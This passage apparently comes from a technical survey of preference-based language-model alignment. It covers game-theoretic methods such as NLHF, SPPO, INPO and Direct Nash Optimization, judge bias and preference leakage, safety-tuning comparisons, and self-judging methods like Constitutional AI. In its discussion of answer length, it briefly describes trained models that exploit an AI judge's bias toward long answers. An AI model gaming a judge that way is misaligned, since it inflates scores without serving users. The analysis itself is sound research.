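The model trained only against the reference model beat it 94% of the time, yet lost to the RLHF model in 85% of comparisons. Learning to beat a fixed opponent evidently did not prepare it for stronger ones. Pure self-play roughly tied with RLHF. Putting a small weight on the reference model helped, although the uneven results for weights between 12.5% and 37.5% suggest some noise. Munos and colleagues did not intend the experiment to show that NLHF is better than RLHF, since the two methods used different judges in training and the settings were not tuned.

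### Playing both sides

Earlier algorithms for preference games trained two policies against each other, which is often unstable and requires two models in memory. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one policy is enough. If both players start with the same policy and use the same learning rule, they make the same update in every round because the game is symmetric. They therefore remain identical, so a single policy can play both sides.

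The learning rule must have *no regret*, meaning that over many rounds its average result is at least nearly as good as that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. The average of the policies from all rounds then approaches an equilibrium. The SPO method rewards each sample according to how many of the policy's other samples it beats, so the reward changes as the policy does.

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language. When three groups' preferences formed a cycle over three options, SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly, while training with a reward model typically settled on a single option. In another test, a four-legged robot moved on a plane, and the judge always preferred positions slightly further around a circle. The robot kept circling as training went on, and covered the circle evenly only on average.

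When Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the judge's answers at random, SPO matched the reward model in some environments but did noticeably worse in others, probably because a reward model averages out some of the errors. They also suggest that ordinary RLHF might approach the equilibrium on average if it collected new comparisons and updated its reward model often enough.

### SPPO

SPPO, the method from Wu and colleagues that appeared earlier in the table of self-play loops, applies the same idea to language models. It starts from the preference update in the example about summer, an old algorithm for solving games called *multiplicative weights*. Let $w_t(y)=P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)$ be the win rate of $y$ against the current policy, and let $Z_t(x)$ be the sum that rescales the new probabilities to add up to one. Taking logarithms of the update gives

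$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}=\eta\,w_t(y)-\log Z_t(x)$$

The sum in $Z_t$ runs over every possible response. DPO removes a similar term by subtracting one response's equation from another's, but SPPO replaces $\log Z_t$ with $\eta/2$. A policy's average win rate against itself is exactly one half, so this is a good approximation when $\eta$ is small. A squared loss then fits the new policy to the equation:

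$$L_{\text{SPPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\Big(\hat w_t(y)-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^{2}\right]$$

where $\hat w_t$ is the win rate estimated from a few samples. A response that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability, a better one should gain and a worse one should lose. DPO's loss can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. SPPO gives each response its own target, which avoids this.

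In the experiments, each round used about 20,000 of the 60,000 prompts in the UltraFeedback dataset. The policy generated five responses to each prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them, and the policy trained on the best and the worst. Wu and colleagues call the starting models "base" models, but both were already instruction-tuned. The scores below are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, and the scores are corrected for its bias toward long answers.

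| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Mistral-7B | 17.11% | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% |
| DPO in rounds, Mistral-7B | 17.11% | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% |
| IPO in rounds, Mistral-7B | 17.11% | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% |
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B | 22.92% | 31.73% | 35.15% | 38.77% |

IPO is a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss on pairs. SPPO's results were strong for small open models in 2024. Using PairRM to choose the best of 16 answers from the original Mistral model reached only 22.45%, so SPPO did more than teach the model to give the answer PairRM would have picked from a sample that size.

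The theory explains these results only loosely. It requires $\eta$ to shrink as the number of rounds grows, but the experiments set it to 1,000. At that value, a response with a 60% win rate has a target probability $e^{100}$ times its current one, and $\eta/2$ is no longer close to $\log Z_t$. As with SPIN, training presumably stopped long before it reached the target. Average answer length rose over the three rounds, from 1,676 to 2,163 characters for Mistral.

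### The average policy and the last one

The guarantee for SPPO applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, and the difference is easy to see with the wedding notes. After one exact update, the divergence from the equilibrium to the policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t)-\eta\,P(\pi^*\succ\pi_t)+\log Z_t$$

In this game the equilibrium mixture wins exactly half the time against any policy, so the middle term is always $\eta/2$. But $\log Z_t$ is never less than $\eta/2$, so the policy can't get closer to the equilibrium in any round. It spirals outwards, taking roughly 40 rounds to circle the equilibrium once at $\eta=2$. The average of the policies can still approach the equilibrium if the steps are small enough. This is called *average-iterate convergence*.

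To use the average, a developer would have to store every past model and pick one at random for each response. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls this impractical for large networks. *Last-iterate convergence*, in which the newest policy itself approaches the equilibrium, avoids the problem. Nash-MD has this property because its pull towards the reference model turns the outward spiral inwards. However, it converges to the regularised equilibrium, not the original one. Neither kind of guarantee is very informative about the final model after only three rounds of training, as in the SPPO experiments.

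### Later methods

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, add the same pull to self-play. In their method, INPO, the ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)\big)$$

It differs from Nash-MD only in the opponent, which is the current policy instead of the blend, and it also converges in the last iterate. INPO doesn't need to estimate win rates either. If both responses in a pair are random samples from the current policy, the result of one comparison is already an unbiased estimate of how well a response does against that policy. The loss on a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ is

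$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}-\eta\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-(1-\eta\beta)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)}-\frac{\eta}{2}\right)^{2}$$

Zhang and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model that scored 16.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three rounds of SPPO raised this to 32.8%, and three rounds of INPO raised it to 42.6%. INPO still reached 41.6% without the KL penalty, so the penalty explains little of its lead over SPPO. One possible source of the rest is the choice of training pairs, which were the best and worst of eight responses rather than the random pairs assumed in the proof. On six academic benchmarks, the two methods scored almost the same, averaging 60.0 for INPO and 59.5 for SPPO.

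When Zhang and colleagues replaced the preference model with a Bradley–Terry reward model, INPO's score fell from 42.6% to 37.6%. This supports using preference models, but the advantage may have come from the preference model's greater accuracy rather than its ability to represent cyclic preferences.

RSPO also adds a penalty to self-play to limit the drift described earlier. Multi-player methods such as MNPO instead train the policy against several opponents at once, either past versions or different models. Cai and Zheng (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that if the payoff is the average win rate against the other players, the NLHF policy is still an equilibrium. MNPO's experiments suggest that varied opponents improve training, but adding players doesn't by itself give the game a better solution.

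The judge also can't reward a good response that the policy never samples. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li et al., 2026) constructs a game in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$, INPO could draw about nine billion samples and still have at least an even chance of remaining far from the equilibrium. A weak penalty (small $\beta$) allows a very rare response to become common at equilibrium, but self-play samples only what the policy already tends to write. The paper proposes training a second policy to look for opponents that expose poorly explored parts of the game. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a practical version of this method consistently outperformed the RLHF and NLHF methods it was compared with.

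Errors by the judge set another limit. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the model unchanged. They sample several answers to a prompt, have a preference model compare every pair, and solve the resulting small game exactly. They measure the resulting policy by its *duality gap*, which is the highest win rate any rival can achieve against the policy minus the policy's lowest win rate against any rival. A policy that always writes the brief wedding note, for instance, has a gap of $0.65-0.35=0.30$.

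The gap is provably at most three times the judge's typical error multiplied by a measure of coverage, which is one divided by the probability of the rarest possible response. No gap can exceed one, so with 20 equally likely responses the bound is informative only if the judge's error is below about 0.017. For some games, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. In experiments, the method matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model on summarisation, so the worst case may be unusual, but more computation can't make up for a judge that is wrong about the responses that matter.

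### Changing the payoff

All these methods use the win probability itself as the payoff, but a designer could transform it first. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies games with the payoff $\Psi(P(y\succ y'\mid x))$ for a general function $\Psi$, without a KL penalty and assuming that no two responses tie exactly.

A game is *Condorcet consistent* if its only solution is the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Shi and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when

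$$\Psi(t)\ge\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t\ge\tfrac12,\qquad \Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t<\tfrac12$$

The function doesn't even have to be increasing, so an inaccurate preference model can still lead to the right response, as long as it correctly identifies which response the majority prefers in every pair and gives a score of one half when a response is compared with itself.

When there is no Condorcet winner, a designer may want to guarantee a mixture. If $\Psi$ is continuous at one half and the game is Condorcet consistent, this requires

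$$\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)\ge2\,\Psi(\tfrac12)\quad\text{for all } t$$

The square root, $\Psi(t)=\sqrt t$, fails this test. A counterexample has three responses in a cycle, each certain to beat the next, and a fourth that loses to each of them two times out of three. Against an even mixture of the three, each response in the cycle scores an average of $(1+0+0.707)/3\approx0.569$, while the fourth scores $\sqrt{1/3}\approx0.577$. The solution is therefore to always give the fourth response, even though each of the other three usually beats it.

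A stricter requirement uses the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. The three wedding notes form a Smith set, and an insulting fourth note that lost to all of them would be outside it. A game is *Smith consistent* if its solutions never use responses from outside the set. For functions continuous at one half, this holds exactly when $\Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)$ below one half and

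$$\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)=2\,\Psi(\tfrac12)\quad\text{for all } t$$

| Payoff | Chooses a Condorcet winner | Always mixes if there is none | Stays in the Smith set |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ (NLHF, SPPO) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $t^2$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| $\sqrt t$ | Yes | No | No |

The log-odds payoff in the second row becomes the RLHF objective if the Bradley–Terry model holds, because the log-odds are then the difference between two scores. RLHF's trouble with cyclic preferences therefore comes from representing comparisons with a single score per response, and a game that uses the log-odds directly doesn't have this problem.

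The equality also requires the judge's probability that response A beats response B and its probability that B beats A to add up to one, whichever response is shown first. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use, including the one in NLHF, don't guarantee this. A developer can restore the symmetry by querying the judge in both orders and averaging each response's two probabilities of winning.

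### Why no payoff matches every target

Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. Both NLHF and RLHF without a penalty always give the first answer. A designer might prefer *preference matching*, in which the model gives the first answer 51% of the time and the second 49% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the target for any number of answers is $\pi^*(y)\propto\exp(r(y))$, so the ratio of two answers' target probabilities equals the odds that the judge prefers one to the other.

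Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff that meets three conditions can make every target the game's only solution. The payoff for two different responses must depend only on the ratio of their target probabilities, which is what comparisons reveal. The payoff when both players give the same response must be a constant. Neither rule may depend on the number of possible responses, $n$.

The proof uses the fact that if the target is the only solution, it must earn the same payoff against every response the opponent could give. This must remain true if a little probability moves from one response to another, which severely restricts the payoff. One payoff that nearly works is the negative of the odds that the judge prefers the opponent's response. Suppose the target is 75% A and 25% B, and identical responses earn 1. The target then earns $0.75\times1-0.25\times3=0$ against A and $0.25\times1-0.75\times\tfrac13=0$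 against B. But with three possible responses, identical responses would have to earn 2, and with $n$ responses, $n-1$. For a language model, $n$ is astronomically large and unknown.

The theorem doesn't rule out matching preferences by other means. With a 50/50 reference model and $\beta=1$, RLHF reproduced the judges' 73% majority in the misconception example, and Shi and colleagues cite a modified form of RLHF designed to match preferences. Both methods rely on a penalty that spreads out the policy, and the theorem assumes there is no such penalty.

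### Serving people who disagree

Munos and colleagues argue that a mixed equilibrium suits a divided population better than a single answer. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle. A tiny change in group sizes can switch RLHF from always giving one response to always giving another, while the Nash mixture changes only slightly. The advantage depends on the cycle, because when a Condorcet winner exists, the Nash policy ignores a minority of 49% just as RLHF does.

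Even a mixture doesn't represent people in proportion to their numbers. The brief wedding note is the first choice of 35% of people but makes up only 20% of the equilibrium, because its probability depends on how strongly funny beats warm. The mixture also depends on the payoff. If the payoff is the log-odds of preference, the equilibrium is about 52% warm, 19% brief and 29% funny. A payoff that depends only on which note the majority prefers gives each a third, and Shi and colleagues prove that this payoff is Smith consistent too. Social choice theory narrows the acceptable answers, but the designer still chooses the shares. A random mixture may also give each user somebody else's favourite.

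Cai and Zheng propose showing each user several answers and letting the user choose. If people split 51% to 49% between two answers, ten samples from the Nash policy will all be the majority's favourite. A policy that gives each answer half the time will include a given user's favourite 75% of the time with two samples and 99.9% of the time with ten.

To find such policies in general, they define a game with $k+1$ players in which each player gives one answer and the user's favourite wins. With $k=1$, this is the ordinary preference game. When all the players use the same equilibrium policy, each wins with probability $1/(k+1)$, and no player can win more often by switching policy alone. So the best of $k$ samples from that policy satisfies the user at least as well as any single rival's answer with probability at least $k/(k+1)$, which is 67% for two samples and 91% for ten. No method can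 guarantee more in general. The guarantee requires users to compare the answers themselves, or a model that can predict which one each user would choose.

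## Experiments that compare the two kinds of objective

The published scores of SPIN, SPPO and INPO can't show whether imitating data or aligning to preferences works better, because the experiments used different starting models, prompts and judges. A fair comparison changes only the rule that decides which answer wins. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) includes such a comparison, and *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) repeats it on another model.

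### Direct Nash Optimization

In theory, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) uses the same exact update as SPPO, with a response's win rate against the current policy as its reward. The updated policy maximises $P(\pi\succ\pi_t)-\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$, and a policy that stays the same scores exactly one half, so

$$P(\pi_{t+1}\succ\pi_t)\;\ge\;\tfrac12+\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

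Every exact round therefore produces a policy that the judge prefers to the previous one. This does not guarantee that the policy steadily approaches the Nash equilibrium. In the wedding-note game, each exact round beats the one before while the policy spirals away from the equilibrium. Rosset (2024) therefore went too far in describing the result as such a guarantee in a talk also titled *Direct Nash Optimization*.

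The practical version is a simple loop:

1. The model in training, or *student*, writes five answers to each prompt.
2. A stronger model, the *teacher*, writes one more. Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo.
3. A judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, rates all six answers side by side on a six-point scale.
4. Each answer rated 5 or 6 forms a pair with every answer rated at least two points lower. A gap of one point is enough if the better answer is the student's.
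5. The student trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, using its own state at the start of the round as the reference model. Some pairs from earlier rounds go back into the mix.
6. The next round starts with new prompts.

Keeping only pairs with a large gap, as in step 4, reduces a mismatch between the theory and the DPO loss. In theory, the model should learn to prefer the better answer with probability $\sigma(w_1-w_2)$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two answers' win rates. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this probability is at most about 0.73, but the DPO loss pushes it towards 1. Tsai and colleagues note that a large gap in ratings need not mean a large gap in win rates, and they did not measure how closely the two correspond.

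### When the teacher's answer can lose

Rosset and colleagues compared three rules for forming pairs. Under the *always-wins* rule, the teacher's answer beats every student answer, as in SPIN. The *teacher-only* rule keeps a pair only if the teacher's answer wins it on the judge's ratings. The *full* rule also lets student answers win, against the teacher or each other. Here is what the rules do with two prompts, each with two student answers:

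| Rule | Teacher rated 6, student 5 and 3 | Teacher rated 4, student 6 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always-wins | Teacher beats both | Teacher beats both |
| Teacher-only | Teacher beats the 3 | No pairs |
| Full | Teacher beats the 3, and the 5 beats the 3 | The 6 beats the teacher and the 3 |

On the second prompt, the always-wins rule trains the student against an answer that the judge rated two points higher than the teacher's. Training under this rule stops when the student's answers have the same distribution as the teacher's, so the rule is an imitation objective. The teacher-only rule yields no more training pairs once the student's answers are no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. Under the full rule, training can continue past the teacher's level as long as the judge's ratings of the student's own answers differ widely.

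Rosset and colleagues started from Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and trained it for three rounds on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the opponent and the judge. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also includes a *length-controlled* win rate, a regression estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

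| Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Average characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.99% | 10.76% | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers | 7.96% | 11.62% | 1,420 | 6.92 |
| Always-wins rule | 16.13% | 16.18% | 1,922 | 7.55 |
| Teacher-only rule | 19.21% | 21.61% | 1,795 | 7.46 |
| Full rule | 24.97% | 22.59% | 2,228 | 7.48 |

The full rule beat the always-wins rule on both win rates, but not on MT-Bench. Most of its lead in length-controlled win rate came from the change that the teacher-only rule also makes, dropping the pairs in which the teacher didn't deserve to win. That added 5.4 points, and letting the student win added only 1.0 more.

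Both objectives, however, lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark with checkable answers. The starting model scored 63.5%, compared with 44.8% after training under the always-wins rule and 54.2% under the full rule. A larger run of the full method, with six rounds and ten times as many prompts, raised the length-controlled win rate to 33%.

### The 2026 replication

Tsai and colleagues rebuilt DNO from its published description and ran it in 2024 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. They call these base models, although both were already instruction-tuned. GPT-4o was the teacher and the judge. It also evaluated the trained models by comparing their answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts with its own answers and with those of an older GPT-4.

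In the main run, Llama's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, 41.6% and then 45.3% over three rounds. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model almost nine times the size, scored 41.4% on the same test. DPO on a fixed set of comparisons reached 37.0%. Mistral improved from 6.8% to 18.4%.

They then compared the rules in separate Llama runs, which also included one without any GPT-4o answers:

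| Training | Length-controlled, vs GPT-4o | Raw, vs GPT-4o | Length-controlled, vs older GPT-4 | Raw, vs older GPT-4 | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 43.90% | 41.77% | 69.46% | 64.21% | 5,324 |
| Teacher-only rule | 37.98% | 38.62% | 60.16% | 60.51% | 4,802 |
| No GPT-4o answers | 36.97% | 40.91% | 55.36% | 66.15% | 2,648 |
| Always-wins rule | 35.17% | 41.99% | 50.30% | 66.81% | 3,207 |

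The three pair rules rank in the same order as before on length-controlled scores, with the full rule 8.7 points ahead of the always-wins rule.

The ratings collected during training suggest that the always-wins rule might fall behind because the student's answers eventually score higher than GPT-4o's. In the first round, GPT-4o rated the student's answers 3.28 on average and its own 4.86. By the third round, the student's average was 0.26 points higher than GPT-4o's.

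| Llama pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer beats a student answer | 25,093 | 12,852 | 6,057 |
| A student answer beats GPT-4o's | 2,373 | 11,342 | 7,602 |
| Share of all pairs won by a student answer | 48.8% | 66.4% | 71.7% |

The full rule thus shifts from imitation towards preference as the student catches up, while the always-wins rule ranks more and more pairs the wrong way round. These counts somewhat overstate how well the student does, because it has five answers to the teacher's one and needs a one-point gap to win, while the teacher needs two. GPT-4o's average rating of its own answers also fell from 4.86 to 4.26, perhaps because the prompts got harder or because it was comparing them with better answers.

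### Raw win rates and answer length

The results differ for raw win rates. Against GPT-4o, the full rule scored 41.77% and the always-wins rule 41.99%, a difference well within the sampling error of up to 1.9 points on each score. Against the older GPT-4, the always-wins rule was 2.6 points ahead.

So the full rule's advantage in this experiment comes entirely from the length correction, which lowers the always-wins score by 6.8 points and raises the full rule's score by 2.1. A correction for a bias towards length would normally do the opposite, because the full rule produced much longer answers. A few extremely long answers may explain this. In the main Llama run, the median answer was 2,796 characters, but about 5% of answers reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. If GPT-4o judged these unfavourably, the regression could have treated length as a disadvantage. Tsai and colleagues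 did not validate the correction for answers this long.

In the original experiments, the full rule led the always-wins rule by 8.8 points before length control and by 6.4 after it. This is better evidence for the full rule than the replication, although it also comes from single runs.

Answers grew longer in both sets of experiments. In the main runs of the replication, Llama's average rose from 2,237 to 3,786 characters and Mistral's from 1,375 to 7,506, even though the rating instructions reserve the sixth point for concise answers. Rosset and colleagues saw the average length of the student's answers jump from 162 words to 671 after one round, then fall to 361. They regarded the jump as effort wasted on a spurious signal. Longer answers can contain more useful information, but a model exploiting a judge's bias toward length would also produce them. Comparing answers of similar length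 would help separate the two explanations.

Another problem is the lack of repeated runs, which makes it hard to know how much of the 8.7-point difference would remain if each rule were run several times. The main Llama run and the full-rule run in the comparison used the same method in different configurations, and their raw win rates against GPT-4o were 48.26% and 41.77%, a difference about twice the largest raw difference between the three rules. In a third set-up, with a cap on training steps, the full rule and the usual two-point gap gave a length-controlled score of only 37.72%.

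Neither set of experiments used human raters to compare the models. The 2020 summarisation experiments described earlier did use them, but they compared supervised learning with RLHF rather than one self-play rule with another.

### Preference leakage

GPT-4o was the teacher, judge and opponent in the replication, which creates a further bias. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines preference leakage as the inflation of a model's score when its training data came from a model related to the judge. The judge may then reward a familiar style instead of a better answer.

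GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of Mistral-7B, called the student, was fine-tuned on each model's answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is $(60-50)/50=20\%$.

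The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so a shared origin doesn't always cause measurable bias. The judges mostly failed to recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart with 82% accuracy. In a follow-up test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

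Leakage also depended on the training method, falling from 23.6% to 5.2% when the large models only chose between pairs of answers and the student trained with DPO. A student seems to pick up much more of a model's style from its text than from its verdicts. In the replication, GPT-4o's text was the winner in 23% to 67% of each round's pairs under the full rule, and in all of them under the always-wins rule. Leakage through style should therefore favour the always-wins rule. But the full rule has the advantage of training on the verdicts of the same judge that later scores the model.

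Tsai and colleagues partly tested this by using Llama 3.1 70B to rate the answers during training. The student's length-controlled win rate then rose by 8.4 points instead of 13.6. The smaller gain could mean that Llama was a less accurate judge, or that the student had learned less about GPT-4o's preferences. GPT-4o still did the final evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

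A detailed checklist doesn't remove this kind of bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether answers met requirements that a program could verify, such as containing no commas. Some judges were over 50% more likely to mark a failed requirement as met when they had written the answer themselves. The bias was worse when judges compared two answers directly, as in AlpacaEval. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

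### Is being preferred by GPT-4o a form of imitation?

If a judge simply prefers whatever it would have written, then training on its preferences is imitation by another route. Suppose its score for an answer is $a\log p_J(y\mid x)$, where $p_J$ is the probability that the judge itself would give that answer. The RLHF solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p_J(y\mid x)^{a/\beta}$$

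With a uniform reference model and $a/\beta=3$, if the judge would give three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the student exaggerates these differences and gives them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time.

Real judges show this tendency. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the models tested rated text higher when it was more predictable to them, whether or not they had written it, and that predictability affected their ratings more than it affected people's. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the analysis accounted for accuracy. Some of this preference may be justified, because a strong judge's own answers are often better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures bias by comparing a judge's ratings of its own answers with separate reference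 judgments of their quality.

But by the third round GPT-4o often rated the student's answers above its own, so its preferences can't be only a bias toward its own text. The student's answers were also much longer than GPT-4o's by then. A judge can also be weaker than the model it trains. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), which used reward models rather than people to score the results, DPO on a weak model's feedback raised the student's average score by 2.61 points, compared with 2.41 for human feedback, and the student did more than copy its weak teacher.

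"Preferred by GPT-4o" is therefore best understood as a preference objective that targets GPT-4o's preferences. These overlap with the way GPT-4o writes, but neither is the same as what people want.

The benchmark is also poorly suited to comparing the rules' stopping points. An exact copy of GPT-4o would score 50% against GPT-4o, more than any trained model scored. The always-wins rule would reach that score if training ran to its stopping point, and the full rule could in principle go higher. The experiments ran for three rounds, so they mainly show which rule improves the model faster.

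### A weak first stage

Gains from a preference objective can also come from a poor starting point. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many training pipelines began with SFT on answers from GPT-3.5 and then used feedback from the stronger GPT-4. The second stage might look effective only because the first used a weaker teacher.

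One study trained several base models, none of them instruction-tuned, on the same set of prompts. One pipeline ran SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO with GPT-4's feedback on the rest. This usually beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers alone, often by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts matched or beat the whole pipeline, even with GPT-4 as the judge. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the first stage, its feedback added little or nothing. The same pattern appeared when Claude replaced GPT-4.

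A toy model with 100 possible answers shows how imitation can beat feedback. The teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Feedback moved the student towards the best answers it had sampled, but it had sampled hardly any as good as the teacher's, so imitation gave a higher average quality. Sharma and colleagues expect feedback to do better once the student samples answers above the teacher's usual level. The Llama student in the replication seems to have reached that stage by the third round.

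The original DNO experiments fit this account less well. SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers barely improved Orca-2.5, while the full rule tripled its raw win rate. Orca-2.5 had already been through SFT, which may be why more SFT helped so little. Tsai and colleagues did not run this control. Their SFT baseline used highly rated answers from 2023 models, many of them probably weaker than Llama 3.1.

Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending their result to human feedback, because GPT-4 can write a good answer about as easily as it can judge one, and this is less often true of people.

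### A comparison on safety

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, measured how often models complied with harmful requests. They trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with SFT and then one round of DPO on 10,000 safety-related prompts, changing only how they built the preference pairs. GPT-4o rated the models' answers to 100 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and they counted a 5 as a failure.

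| How the pairs were built | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer always beats the model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| Reward model picks best and worst from 11 models' answers | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Reward model picks best and worst of the model's own answers | 16% | 3% | 29% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 27% | 25% | 41% |

All six models had their lowest failure rate when a reward model ranked their own answers. The methods hardly differed on general benchmarks, and Llama 3.1 averaged 58% with each of the three synthetic methods in the table.

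Wang and colleagues think the answers were too easy to tell apart in the pairs where GPT-4o's always won. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. The model could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style without learning what made an answer safe. In a similar set-up with human-chosen answers as the winners, matching the lengths of the two sides or cleaning up their formatting did not help, so the distinguishing features must be subtler. SPIN's loss has the same weakness, because the model can lower it by learning any difference between the two sources. Later rounds might correct this, since a model that has copied the style must find some other difference, but Wang and colleagues trained for only one round.

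The always-wins pairs also differ from the others in both who wrote the answers and how the winner was chosen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. The result also depends on how safety is measured. By GPT-4o's ratings, Llama 2 7B failed on 53% of requests after always-wins training and on 10% after training on its own ranked answers, but a cruder keyword-based measure gave 64% and 66%.

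## Letting a model judge its own answers

In the experiments above, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o judged the answers of weaker models. The developer of the strongest model has no better one to ask, but can have the model judge its own answers. People may then never rate a response, but they still decide what the judge has to answer. Four methods differ mainly in how they do this:

| Method | What people supply | What the model scores |
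|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | A short list of principles | Which of two responses follows the principles better |
| Self-rewarding training | Sample dialogues and sample ratings | Each response, with a grade |
| Reinforcement learning from meta-evaluation (RLME) | Questions that apply to any response | How probable the desired answer to each question is |
| Internal coherence maximization (ICM) | A task description and simple rules of logic | How well a whole set of verdicts fits together |

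### Written principles

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful responses. People wrote a short list of principles, the constitution, and a model applied it. Two of the aims were to have AI systems help supervise other AI systems and to let developers change the objective by editing the list, without collecting new labels.

In *AutoAlign*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the method as two stages. In the first, the model answers prompts meant to elicit harmful content, criticises each answer against the principles and revises it. It then trains on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful examples. In the second stage, the model writes two responses to each prompt and judges which is safer. It judges each pair in both orders to cancel any position bias, and ties are discarded. The model then trains on the remaining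 pairs with DPO.

On the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench, Mistral v0.1 scored 54% before training, 75% after the first stage and 86% after the second. The newer Mistral v0.2 went from 81% to 91% and then 92%. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating revised answers, before the model had compared any pairs, although the helpful examples may also have contributed.

The principles determine only part of what the model learns. An instruction to choose the most harmless response doesn't define which responses are harmless, so the model relies on its existing idea of harm.

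A related method needs no judge. Qwen2-7B answers each prompt under two instructions, one asking for a user-friendly response and the other for a confusing one, and DPO treats the first response as the preferred one. This raised the model's MT-Bench score from 5.03 to 7.29, about as much as training on the UltraChat dialogues did. Qwen2-7B is nominally a base model, but Lu and colleagues note that the last phase of its pre-training already included instructions. The same may be true of other recent base models.

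### Self-rewarding training

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. One model writes several responses to a prompt, grades them, and trains with DPO to prefer the higher-graded ones. The judge and the policy share parameters, so training can improve both. Meta-rewarding training also has the model compare its own judgments and train on the better ones, to keep the judge improving.

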